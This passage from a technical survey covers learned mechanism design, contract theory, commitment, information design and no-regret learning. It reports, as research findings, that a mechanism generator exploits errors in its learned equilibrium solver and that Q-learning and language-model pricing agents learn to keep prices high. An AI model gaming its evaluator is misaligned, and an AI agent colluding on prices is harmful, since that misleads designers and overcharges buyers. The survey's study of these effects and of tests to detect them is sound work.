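where ρ is a positive constant. An inner loop looks for each bidder's best lie by gradient ascent, and the weights λ rise for as long as lying still pays.

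A one-item example shows why the weights must rise. If a bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the best truthful mechanism charges 0.5 and earns 0.25. A network that always hands over the item and charges 60% of the bid would earn 0.3 if bids were truthful, but a bidder can report 0 and pay nothing, for an average gain of 0.3. Ignoring the squared term, the loss is the weight times this gain, minus revenue. At a weight of 0.1, the network's loss is −0.27, which is better than the truthful mechanism's −0.25, but at a weight of 0.5 it rises to −0.15, which is worse.

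Even a little regret can inflate the measured revenue. Suppose a network charges 0.5 plus 2% of any amount by which the bid exceeds 0.5. On honest bids it earns 0.2525, 1% more than any truthful mechanism can, with an average regret of only 0.0025. Once bidders learn to bid exactly 0.5, the extra revenue disappears. A network that beats the known optimum is therefore overcharging honest bidders.

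Later designs are built so that agents can't gain by lying. Some networks learn the parameters of an affine maximiser, a variant of VCG that gives each agent a weight and each outcome a bonus, and remains truthful whatever the weights and bonuses are. Others, such as GemNet (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024), learn a menu of bundles and prices for each bidder and assign the entry the bidder likes best. The best mechanism may not be an affine maximiser, though, and the designer of a menu system must make sure that two bidders never choose the same item.

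For a network without such a structure, low measured regret does not certify truthfulness. Measured regret is an average over sampled bids, so it can miss rare bids at which a bidder gains a lot by lying, and gradient ascent may not find the best lie even at the sampled bids. Checking every case is rarely possible. With ten items and ten possible values for each, a single bidder has 10¹⁰ types and about 10²⁰ pairs of true and reported types. A solver can try to analyze the whole network at once, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of common networks is NP-complete. In the charger example, by contrast, every honesty condition is a constraint in the linear program, so any solution is provably truthful.

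### An equilibrium solver inside the training loop

RegretNet and its successors are built to find truthful mechanisms, so their designers know what the agents should do. In many other design problems, agents have no private information to report and simply choose actions. To evaluate a set of payments or taxes, the designer has to predict the equilibrium. To improve them by gradient descent, the designer also needs to know how the equilibrium shifts when a payment changes slightly.

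Nash equilibria are poorly suited to this search because they are hard to compute, a game may have several, and a small change in payoffs can make one disappear. Thoma and colleagues instead use approximate correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, with a tolerance of ε = 0.01. The set of these equilibria is convex, so exactly one has maximum entropy, meaning its probabilities are the most evenly spread. When ε is above 0, this equilibrium changes smoothly with the payoffs almost everywhere.

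Computing it exactly at every training step would be too slow, so they first train a network that takes a game's payoffs and predicts this equilibrium. They then freeze that network and attach it to a second one, the mechanism generator. Each training step has four parts:

1. The generator receives a description of a design problem and outputs payments, taxes or payoffs.
2. The frozen solver predicts the equilibrium of the resulting game.
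3. The program computes the designer's loss at that equilibrium.
4. Gradients flow back through the solver and update the generator's weights.

Both networks treat agents and actions symmetrically, so relabelling the agents or actions just relabels the output. This lets one generator per task handle two-agent games of different sizes, up to 16 actions each. A trained generator produces a mechanism for a new problem in one pass, without a new search.

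Thoma and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the first, a principal cannot see the agents' actions, so it offers payments that depend on an observed result. In the second, the generator must produce a game whose equilibrium matches a given distribution over joint actions.

The third task is scheduling. Two agents each send a job to a machine, jobs on the same machine run in random order, and the designer uses taxes to make the last job finish sooner. Suppose either job takes 1 hour on machine A and 1.6 hours on machine B. An agent that shares machine A waits an average of 1.5 hours for its job to finish, so both agents choose machine A and the last job finishes after 2 hours. If the designer taxes sharing machine A by the equivalent of 0.2 hours of waiting, one agent prefers machine B, and the last job finishes after 1.6 hours.

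The table shows average results on random games, first at the equilibrium the learned solver predicts and then at the one an exact solver finds.

| Task | Equilibrium | Learned solver | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments: gain for the principal (higher is better) | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Matching: distance from the target (lower is better) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
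| | Coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time (lower is better) | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
| | Coarse | −0.211 | −0.050 |

On average, the learned mechanisms are improvements even under the exact solver. In the matching task, for example, a game with a uniform equilibrium would be at a distance of 0.400. But in the payment task with correlated equilibria, four fifths of the apparent gain disappears under the exact solver, and the learned payments leave the principal worse off in 48% of the games. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator exploits the learned solver's errors, and they propose continuing to train the solver on the games the generator produces. Better mechanisms were often close to the learned ones. A local search starting from the learned payments raised the gain under the exact solver from 0.05 to 0.29.

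Even the exact figures describe only one equilibrium of each game, and the agents may reach another. In games of this size, the designer can check how much worse another equilibrium could be. A game with 16 actions per agent has 256 joint actions and 480 obedience conditions, so a linear program can quickly find the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the designer. If the mechanism does well even there, it will do at least as well in every other correlated equilibrium, which training alone cannot guarantee. However, both the training and the check need the full payoff table, so neither is practical for a large fleet.

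## Contracts and commitments

The warehouse operator may know every firm's costs but be unable to see what a firm does. Suppose a firm can service its robot before a shift, at a cost of 2, or skip the service. The robot finishes its deliveries with probability 0.8 after a service and 0.3 without one, and finishing is worth 10 to the operator. The operator sees only whether the robot finished, so its payment can depend only on that. Economists call this a hidden-action problem and the payment rule a contract.

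If the operator pays t for success, the firm earns an average of 0.8t − 2 by servicing the robot and 0.3t by skipping the service. Servicing is at least as good for the firm when t ≥ 4. At exactly 4 the firm is indifferent, and theorists assume that it does what the operator prefers, since paying a cent more would make servicing the better choice. The operator keeps 0.8 × (10 − 4) = 4.8 on average. If the operator paid nothing, the firm would skip the service and the operator would get an average of 3.

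The firm makes an average profit of 1.2, because it could also earn 1.2 on average by skipping the service and relying on luck. If the operator could observe the service, it would pay 2 and keep 6. Hidden action can also prevent useful work. If success were worth v, servicing would raise welfare whenever v exceeded 4, but the operator would find it worthwhile to induce servicing only if v were at least 6.4. Charging the firm an entry fee of 1.2 would fix this, but the standard model rules out payments from the agent to the designer.

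### One linear program per action

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, describe the general method, which goes back to Grossman and Hart in 1983. Let action i cost the agent cᵢ and lead to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ, and let tⱼ be the payment for outcome j. The cheapest contract that induces action i minimises Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ subject to tⱼ ≥ 0 and

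Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ, for every other action k.

The designer solves one such linear program per action and picks the action with the highest expected reward minus payment.

Some actions have no such contract. Suppose the firm could also do a hasty service that costs 1.5 and gives a 0.55 chance of success. Tossing a coin between a full service and none gives the same chance of success at an average cost of 1, so whatever the payment, the firm does better with one of those two options than with the hasty service.

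The best contract can also pay less for a better outcome. Suppose careless driving delivers ten parcels or none with equal probability, while careful driving costs the firm 1 and delivers six parcels 90% of the time and ten otherwise. Each parcel is worth 1 to the operator. The best contract pays 1.11 for six parcels and nothing for ten, because only a careful driver delivers exactly six. This gives a firm with ten parcels to deliver a reason to hide four of them.

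A linear contract, which pays a fixed share of the reward, avoids this. In a three-action example from Dütting and co-authors, the best linear contract earns the designer 3, and the best contract of any kind earns 3.5. With n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. But when the designer knows only some of the agent's possible actions, the contract with the highest worst-case payoff is linear.

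### Too many results to list

If the operator gives a firm thirty tasks and sees which ones succeed, there are over a billion possible results. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) study this case in *The Complexity of Contracts*. They assume that each action gives every task its own independent chance of success and that the rewards for the tasks add up. The linear program then has a variable for every set of successful tasks but only one constraint per alternative action. Some optimal contract therefore pays for at most one result per alternative action, but the difficulty is finding those results.

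The designer should pay for results that are likely under the desired action and unlikely under the alternatives. With one alternative, the ratio of a result's probabilities under the two actions is a product with one factor per task, so the designer can consider each task separately. With two alternatives, the ellipsoid method requires finding the result that best separates the desired action from a weighted mixture of the alternatives. A result's probability under the mixture is a sum of two products, so success at a task may count against one alternative but in favour of the other. Finding the best contract is NP-hard with three or more actions.

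Finding a good contract becomes easier if the recommended action only has to give the agent a payoff within a small amount δ of its best, with expected rewards scaled to be at most 1. For any fixed number of actions, an algorithm can then find a contract at least as good for the designer as the best one under which the recommended action is exactly optimal for the agent. Its running time is polynomial in the number of tasks and 1/δ.

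The designer can also remove the agent's remaining incentive to deviate. For δ = 0.01, the designer pays 90% of the original contract plus 10% of the reward. The agent gains from switching actions only through its share of the reward, so any action it might now prefer must leave the designer with nearly as much. If the designer's payoff under the original contract was Π, its payoff under the new one is at least 0.9(Π − 0.1).

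When the number of actions is unlimited, approximating the best contract within any constant factor is NP-hard. Even if the incentive constraints are relaxed by δ = 3 × 10⁻⁷, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 40% of the best payoff under the exact constraints. With a larger fixed δ, a linear contract secures a constant fraction of the total welfare.

### Agents that choose several actions

A firm may also combine actions. In a warehouse version of an example from *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021), cleaning the sensors gives a 0.3 chance of success, updating the maps also gives 0.3, and doing both gives 0.5. Replacing the robot gives 0.6, whatever else the firm does. The success function is submodular. For example, cleaning adds 0.3 by itself, 0.2 after a map update and nothing after a replacement.

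The stricter gross-substitutes condition requires that raising one action's cost never makes the agent drop another action. Suppose the firm receives the full value of success, 1, and the costs are 0.1 for cleaning, 0.1 for the map update and 0.31 for replacement. The firm then cleans and updates, for a profit of 0.3. If the cost of cleaning rises to 0.15, the firm would earn 0.25 from that plan and 0.29 from replacement, so it switches to replacement. It drops the map update even though the update's cost has not changed, so this function is not gross substitutes.

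When the only results are success and failure, the designer just has to choose the agent's share of the reward. It needs to check only the critical shares at which the agent changes its choice, since any higher share buys the same actions for more money. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, gives an example with gross substitutes, where A is the cheapest action and C the most expensive:

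| Share | Agent's actions | Chance of success | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 0.25 | 0.238 |
| 0.10 | B | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | A, B | 0.55 | 0.413 |
| 0.50 | A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.400 |

Under gross substitutes, each change in the agent's choice either adds an action or swaps one for a more expensive one. Suppose we number the actions from cheapest to most expensive and add up the numbers of the chosen actions. This total rises at every change (here it goes 1, 2, 3, 6) and cannot exceed n(n + 1)/2 for n actions. Twenty actions therefore give at most 210 critical shares, although they form over a million sets. A greedy algorithm finds the agent's choice at any share, so the method takes polynomial time.

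*Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur, 2023) extends the approach to supermodular rewards, where actions reinforce one another. As the agent's share rises, the agent may add actions but never drops any, so with n actions there are at most n critical shares.

For submodular rewards, finding the best share is NP-hard even when only two shares could be optimal, because it is hard to work out what the agent would do at each. The number of critical shares can also be exponential, but the proof does not rely on this. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm that can look up only the success probabilities of sets it chooses approximates the optimum within any constant factor.

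If the designer can also ask which set the agent would choose at given costs, it can get within a factor 1 − ε of the best payoff with about n²/ε questions. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the agent's own problem of choosing a set. If the agent cannot solve that problem either, it may not respond as the theory predicts.

### Paying a team

With several agents, the designer has to decide whom to pay. Suppose two firms can each work on a project at a cost of 0.25. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one works and 0.75 if both do, and success is worth 1. One firm working alone needs a share of 0.5, which leaves the designer an expected 0.25. When both work, each raises the chance of success by only 0.25, so each needs a share of 0.25/0.25 = 1, and the designer would have to pay out twice what the project earns.

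In general, an agent's share must be its cost divided by its marginal contribution to the chance of success. Choosing the best team is NP-hard even if the contributions add up, but in that case an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) gives a constant-factor approximation for submodular rewards and for the larger class XOS, although for XOS the algorithm must be able to query which team is best at given prices.

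The method looks for a team S in which each agent's marginal contribution mᵢ is at least √(2cᵢf(S)), where f(S) is the team's chance of success. Squaring and rearranging gives

cᵢ/mᵢ ≤ mᵢ/(2f(S)).

The left side is the agent's share. For these rewards the marginal contributions add up to at most f(S), so the shares add up to at most 1/2, and the designer keeps at least half the reward. The algorithm finds such a team by giving each agent a price proportional to the square root of its cost, picking the team with the highest value minus prices, and removing agents if the team is too large. In the main case, Feldman's outline of the proof guarantees only 1/128 of the best payoff. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* rules out guarantees above 70% for submodular teams when the algorithm can look up only success probabilities, unless P = NP.

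*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) studies teams in which every agent chooses a set of actions. One contract can then have several equilibria, as in the game of cooperation and safety. When rewards are submodular, a polynomial-time algorithm using the same two kinds of question can still find a contract that guarantees a constant fraction of the best payoff in every equilibrium.

The key step is to start from a plan S in which no agent gains by dropping some of its actions, and pay every agent slightly more than twice as much. In any equilibrium of the new contract, no agent gains by adding the actions it is missing from S, so those actions would add at most half of what they contributed in the original plan. These original contributions total at most f(S), the plan's chance of success, so adding all the missing actions would raise the equilibrium's chance of success by at most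 f(S)/2. Adding them would bring that chance to at least f(S), so it must already be at least f(S)/2.

For submodular rewards, efficient algorithms can approximate the best contract within a constant factor when agents can combine actions or when total payments must stay below a fixed limit. *One Action Too Many* (2025) shows that when both conditions hold, no efficient algorithm achieves any finite factor.

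Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* that even with two agents and supermodular rewards, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any finite approximation factor unless P = NP. They construct rewards for which moving money from one agent to the other, while keeping the total fixed, takes the agents' actions through exponentially many combinations. Each combination encodes a subset of some given numbers, and the designer can make a profit only if one subset has a particular sum. For subadditive rewards and n agents, they achieve an approximation factor proportional to √n, which matches the known lower bound.

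### Moving first

A contract works because the designer fixes the payments before the agent acts. A designer that also plays in the game can commit to its own strategy in the same way. Thoma and colleagues trace the study of leaders, the players who commit first, to Stackelberg's 1934 work on markets with two firms.

Suppose the operator's own robot takes the main or the side aisle, and a leasing firm sends its robot to dock A or B. The operator's payoff comes first:

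| | Dock A | Dock B |
|---|---|---|
| **Main aisle** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Side aisle** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The main aisle is better for the operator whatever the firm does. Without commitment, the operator therefore takes the main aisle, the firm chooses dock A, and the operator gets 2. If the operator commits to the side aisle, the firm chooses dock B and the operator gets 3. If the operator commits to a coin toss between the aisles, the firm is indifferent between the docks and chooses dock B, and the operator gets 3.5 on average.

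Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader can find its best commitment by solving one linear program per follower action. For each dock, the program finds the best probabilities for the operator (the leader), subject to the firm (the follower) preferring that dock. Finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, but commitment is easier because only the follower has to play a best response. The firm must also believe that the operator will randomize with the probabilities it committed to. If the firm sees only which aisle the robot took each night, it may need many nights to learn them.

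The method becomes impractical when the leader does not know which of many types of firm it faces. With twenty possible types and three actions each, the types can respond in about 3.5 billion ways, and each way needs its own linear program. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard when the firm's type is uncertain.

### Choosing what to reveal

A designer that knows more than the agent can also commit to a rule for sharing information. Suppose 30% of jobs are easy, only the operator knows which, and a firm accepts a job if it is at least 50% likely to be easy. The firm accepts 30% of jobs if the operator reveals everything and none if it reveals nothing. The operator gets the most jobs accepted by recommending every easy job and a random 3/7 of the hard ones. Half of the recommended jobs are then easy, so the firm accepts all of them, or 60% of the total.

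This too is a linear program, with obedience conditions like those of a correlated equilibrium. Its size is polynomial in the numbers of actions and possible situations. But if the firm chooses among fifty jobs that may each be easy or hard, there are 2⁵⁰ situations. Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu showed in 2016 that the best rule can be found in polynomial time if the jobs' qualities are independent and identically distributed. If the qualities are independent but have different distributions, computing the designer's best payoff is #P-hard. Dughmi and Xu also gave an efficient method that needs only samples of the possible situations, if the designer accepts a small loss and the agent tolerates slightly imperfect advice.

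*The Complexity of Contracts* proves that this sampling method has no counterpart for contracts without strong extra assumptions. The right payment for a result depends on how well that result distinguishes one action from another, and the most informative result may be so rare that it never appears in the samples.

### Contracts for learning agents

AI companies usually charge by the token or by subscription, so customers pay for an agent's activity whether or not it helps. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen suggest paying AI agents for results instead, such as the audience engagement a marketing agent achieves.

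*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extends contracts to agents that act over many steps. In each state, the designer offers payments for the possible outcomes, the agent takes a hidden action, and the outcome determines the next state. In each round of the paper's method, the agent learns its best response to the current payments. The designer then learns which action it wants in each state and solves a linear program for the cheapest payments that induce it. If there are T steps, the method needs at most T + 1 rounds to reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the designer's offer is optimal in every state that might arise.

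That requirement rules out some profitable threats. In their two-step example, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9, and success is worth 14/9 to the designer. The smallest payment for success that induces effort is 1, which gives the agent an expected 0.1 per step and the designer 0.5. A designer that could commit would threaten to offer nothing in the second step if the first failed. The agent would then work for a payment of 0.9 in the first step, and the designer's expected total would rise from 1 to about 1.06. But after a failure the designer would rather offer the payment again, so an agent that knew this would ignore the threat. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the version in which the designer commits to all its payments in advance.

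Learned payments are slightly wrong, and even a small underpayment can be expensive. If the operator in the servicing example pays 4.01 instead of 4, it loses 0.008. If it pays 3.99, the firm skips the service and the operator's payoff drops from 4.8 to 1.8. Ivanov and colleagues therefore propose small extra payments as a safety margin. On randomly generated decision trees, the learned contracts came within 1–2% of the best payoff even without this margin.

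The largest experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for any other coin, so selfish agents take each other's coins. The designer learned payments that raised total welfare to the level of fully cooperative agents and cost just over 30% of that welfare. New agents trained from scratch under these payments followed the designer's recommendations in 80–90% of states and kept welfare close to that level. Spending the same amount on a fixed bonus proportional to welfare was much less effective.

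In the Coin Game, however, the designer sees both agents' moves and pays for the joint action, with payments meant to make obedience each agent's best choice whatever the other does. The experiment therefore doesn't test hidden action, and is closer to Monderer and Tennenholtz's k-implementation than to the servicing example.

A designer that does not know the outcome probabilities has to learn the contract by trial and error. Linear contracts are much easier to learn this way, since paying the agent a share slightly above the best one costs the designer little. According to the survey by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, halving the average loss against the best linear contract takes about eight times as many rounds. For unrestricted contracts with ten outcomes, the known lower bound implies a factor of about 4,000.

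The agent may be mistaken as well. If the firm believes that servicing gives a 0.9 chance of success when the true chance is 0.8, a payment of 3.33 is enough to make it service its robot, and the operator keeps 5.33. The firm would earn more by not servicing. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 20 random problems with five states, three actions and three steps. When the agent's model of the environment was wrong, the designer promised more in total but paid less on average and ended up better off, while the agent earned less than it expected.

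To exploit or correct such a mistake, the designer must know what the agent believes. In Yılmaz and colleagues' approach, the designer starts with a finite list of possible agent models, offers contracts that suit one of them, and updates its beliefs based on how the agent responds. The agent's own model stays fixed. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) studies the harder case in which the designer and the agents all learn at once.

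## Whether learning agents reach an equilibrium

Most of the designs described so far work only if the agents play an equilibrium. Real agents often start without knowing the game and adjust their actions as payoffs come in, so the designer needs to know where this process leads. Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned in hindsight.

### Two kinds of regret

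Suppose a robot chooses between dock A, dock B and parking 1,000 times, and the payoffs change halfway through:

| | Dock A | Dock B | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds 1–500** | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| **Rounds 501–1,000** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot starts with dock A and then always picks the option with the highest total so far. It stays with dock A for 750 rounds, gaining 250 and then losing it, and parks for the last 250 rounds, finishing with a total of 0.

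Regret is how much more per round an agent would have earned by always taking the best single action. The robot has no regret, because always choosing dock B or always parking would have earned 0 in total, and always choosing dock A would have lost 250. Swap regret is how much more per round an agent would have earned by consistently replacing each of its actions with another. The robot would have earned 250 more by going to dock B whenever it parked, so its swap regret is 0.25 per round.

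Swap regret matters when somebody else controls the payoffs. Suppose a rival decides which row applies. The rival gets 2 when the robot parks under the second row, loses 2 when the robot uses dock B or parks under the first row, and gets nothing when the robot uses dock A. The rival would average at most 0 if it committed to a fixed mixture of the rows and the robot responded optimally, but it averages 0.5 by switching rows halfway through. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses a similar game to show that a rival can exploit many agents with low regret, and proves that the rival gains no lasting advantage over agents with low swap regret.

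A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero whatever the payoffs are. No deterministic rule achieves this. If the payoff is always 0 for the action the rule is about to choose and 1 for all others, the agent earns nothing, while some fixed action pays at least half the time. The exponential weights algorithm therefore randomises, and an action's probability grows exponentially with its past total. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret after n rounds is at most

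2√(ln k / n).

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.03. If the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, the best-known variant needs about 17 times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

In 2007 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with vanishing swap regret. The agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each action. It sets its action probabilities so that picking a copy with those probabilities, then drawing an action from that copy's output, yields each action with the same probability as before. The copy for parking has low regret, so it cannot keep choosing parking while dock B does better. With the best choice of algorithm, swap regret is at most 2√(k ln k / n), or about 0.1 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds.

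### From low regret to equilibrium

After agents have played n rounds, a mediator could pick one round at random and tell each agent the action it took in that round. An agent that obeys gets its average payoff over the n rounds. An agent that commits to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation gets the average payoff that action would have earned, so it gains at most its regret. If every agent's regret is at most ε, the record of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε. An agent that hears its recommendation first can choose a different replacement for each action, so it gains at most its swap regret. If every agent has low swap regret, the record is an approximate correlated equilibrium.

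The agents don't need a mediator or to know one another's payoffs, and the number of rounds does not grow with the number of agents. If fifty robots with two actions each run exponential weights, about 28,000 rounds reduce each robot's expected regret to 0.01, even though the payoff table has 10¹⁵ cells.

For learning agents to reach a correlated equilibrium, only their average play has to settle down. In one of Hartline's examples, two agents play rock, paper, scissors for a stake of 1, but each loses 6 if they tie. If they take turns switching to their best response, they cycle forever through the six combinations that are not ties. Their average play over this cycle is a correlated equilibrium, and each agent's average payoff is 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, they randomise evenly, tie a third of the time and each lose 2 on average.

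Learning agents can also settle on a bad outcome. In the game of cooperation and safety, two agents that always play safe have no regret, and welfare stays at 6 instead of 8. But some guarantees from earlier sections still hold. The congestion taxes of Paccagnan and Gairing limit the loss in every coarse correlated equilibrium, so the limit also applies to agents with vanishing regret.

### Why learning can miss Nash equilibria

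In two-agent zero-sum games, the average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium. In general games, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so no learning dynamics can always find one in polynomial time unless PPAD = P. Other obstacles come from limits on what the agents know, and these would remain even if PPAD = P.

In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied uncoupled dynamics, in which an agent's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on the observed play, but not on the other agents' payoffs. They proved that no smooth dynamics of this kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. An agent must adjust in the same way in all games that give it the same payoffs, but the equilibrium also depends on the other agents' payoffs. Agents that guess strategies at random and test whether they form an equilibrium can reach one despite this result, but they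 may need exponential time.

Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2017 that if n agents each have two actions and know only their own payoffs, they may need to exchange a number of bits exponential in n to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, even when a small constant error is allowed. Each agent's action reveals only one bit per round, so uncoupled learning can also take exponentially many rounds.

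Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove (2023) studied continuous rules that compute the agents' next strategies from their current ones. They proved that for some games, every such rule fails to reach a Nash equilibrium from at least some starting points, even if it is tailored to the game with knowledge of everybody's payoffs. The proof uses special games in which tiny changes to the payoffs matter, but for approximate equilibria with a small enough error, the result covers a non-negligible share of all games.

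### When each strategy is a whole plan

Blum and Mansour's method needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of strategies. An agent that plans thirty yes/no decisions in advance has about a billion. In 2023 two groups, Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, and Peng and Rubinstein, found algorithms that reach swap regret ε in about

(log N)^(1/ε)

rounds for N strategies, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. For the billion plans and ε = 0.2, this is about 4 million rounds, compared with 27 billion for the older method. At ε = 0.1 it is 15 trillion, and the older method is faster again.

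Anagnostides and colleagues proved that no algorithm can make the number of rounds polynomial in both 1/ε and the size of the decision tree. In their construction, the agent picks one of several options, the environment picks a question, and the agent answers yes or no. A plan for one option is a list of answers, and two random lists agree on about half the questions. A linear payoff can therefore reward one list and give almost nothing to the others. This let them reuse an earlier construction in which only one of exponentially many actions gives a reward in each round.

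The proof relies on no hardness assumption and holds even for learners with unlimited computing power. But the bound is weak at practical sizes. Ignoring constants, it exceeds 22,000 rounds only when the tree has more than 10¹⁴ leaves and ε is below one millionth. The bound also applies only to what a learner can guarantee against every sequence of payoffs, so particular agents learning together may do better.

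### Paying learners towards a target

Low regret does not lead agents to a good equilibrium, but it makes them respond to payments in a predictable way. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, show how a designer can use this. The method extends the free promises of k-implementation. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a pure Nash equilibrium as the target, the designer pays an agent in each round:

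- nothing if the agent does not play its part in the target;
- a small bonus α if all agents play their parts;
- 1 + α if the agent plays its part and some other agent does not.

With these payments, an agent always earns at least α more by playing its part than by deviating. If the others play their parts, its own part was already a best response, and if they don't, the extra payment of 1 covers anything it could lose. So an agent whose total regret, counting the payments, is at most R can deviate from the target in at most R/α rounds.

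With two agents and T rounds, each agent receives at most αT in bonuses and R/α in compensation for the other's deviations. Setting α = √(R/T) makes these two bounds equal. If R is √T, then over a million rounds each agent leaves the target in at most 3.2% of rounds and receives at most 0.063 per round. Over 100 million rounds, these bounds fall to 1% and 0.02, but the bound on each agent's total payment rises from about 63,000 to 2 million.

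The designer's total budget has to keep growing. If it were fixed, the designer could afford to disrupt a bad equilibrium only a limited number of times, so agents could stay at that equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds and still have vanishing regret.

The designer must know the agents' payoffs and a bound on their regret, and must see every agent's action. In games with several moves, no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough in general unless the designer also sees what agents would have done in situations that never arose. If the cap grows over time instead, the guaranteed bound on the average payment over T rounds falls only in proportion to T^(−1/8), which is still 0.1 after 100 million rounds. Steering to a mixed or correlated equilibrium also requires the designer to send the agents recommendations.

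The designer has to compute the target before using the basic method, and finding a good Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that computes the best equilibrium while steering the agents towards it, but its guarantees depend on the size of the full game tree.

A designer that does not know the payoffs can learn them through payments. It would learn little by raising the payment for one action until the agent switches to it, because a learner reacts to its whole history. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the designer instead plays a zero-sum game against the agent, choosing payments that keep the agent's total reward as low as possible. In equilibrium the payments exactly cancel the differences between the agent's utilities, so the designer can infer those differences from the average payments. The number of rounds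 is polynomial in the number of joint actions, which is impractical for fifty robots.

### Prices that stay high

Suppose two leasing firms use software to quote a price per trip, and the operator always hires the cheaper firm. In a single round, the equilibrium price is close to cost, because each firm gains by undercutting any higher price. But learning software does not always reach that price. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts, although nobody had programmed them to do so. In 2022, Banchio and Skrzypacz observed high prices even among programs with no memory of past prices. Hartline explains that these programs treat payoffs as random draws from a fixed distribution, although the payoffs change as the rival learns.

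In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, including each against itself. After 10 million rounds, prices were competitive in 25 of the pairings. The main exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours actions it has tried less often. Against itself, it kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. When both algorithms saw only their own profits, prices took a median of 600,000 rounds to become competitive, which is more than a year at one price a minute.

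Agents built on language models could keep prices high or compete, depending on how the seller deployed them. When the models received the full history, including the rival's prices, and set one price per round, they kept prices high. When they received a summary of past results and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 rounds, their prices moved towards cost. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, so both prices stayed above cost. Checking the model and its prompt is therefore not enough to predict the price.

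A regulator could test for swap regret instead. In this market, agents with vanishing swap regret eventually earn at most the margin of a single price step, whereas ordinary no-regret learning allows high prices. Hartline describes a statistical test that uses sales data but not source code. With enough data, it passes sellers whose swap regret is at most r and fails those above 2r. However, the regulator may not know a seller's true cost, and a high price can look like the competitive price of a seller with higher costs.

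### Equilibria in which recommendations have no value

Some laws and proposals are meant to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging any information. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) ask whether agents can learn well without creating valuable information. They define an information-value-free equilibrium as a correlated equilibrium in which each agent could do just as well with some fixed action.

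The best mediator for the crossing meets this condition. Each robot averages 5.25 by obeying, and would also average 5.25 by always pushing on while the other obeyed. A mediator that tosses a coin to decide which robot yields does not meet the condition, because each robot averages 4.5 by obeying and would average at most 4 by always taking the same action while the other obeyed.

Every Nash equilibrium is information-value-free, so an information-value-free equilibrium always exists. With two agents, a computer can find one by solving a linear program for each possible pair of best fixed actions, one per agent. If each agent has ten actions, that is 100 programs.

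Learning one is much harder, because the agents would need vanishing swap regret without doing better than their best fixed action. At the docks, a robot with no swap regret must use dock A for the first 500 rounds, since the payoffs might never change. After the change, it can use dock A at most 250 more times, or it would have done better to park whenever it used dock A. It never parks after the change, because dock B pays more, so it uses dock B at least 250 times. It earns at least 250, while no fixed action earns more than 0. The timing of the robot's changes of action gives valuable information about when the payoffs changed.

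Hartline and colleagues extend this argument to two learning agents, one with vanishing swap regret and the other a smooth learner, which shifts only gradually towards a slightly better action. In some games, their average play stays a fixed distance from every information-value-free equilibrium, and so from every Nash equilibrium. Smooth learners include exponential weights and gradient ascent, but not agents that guess and test strategies.

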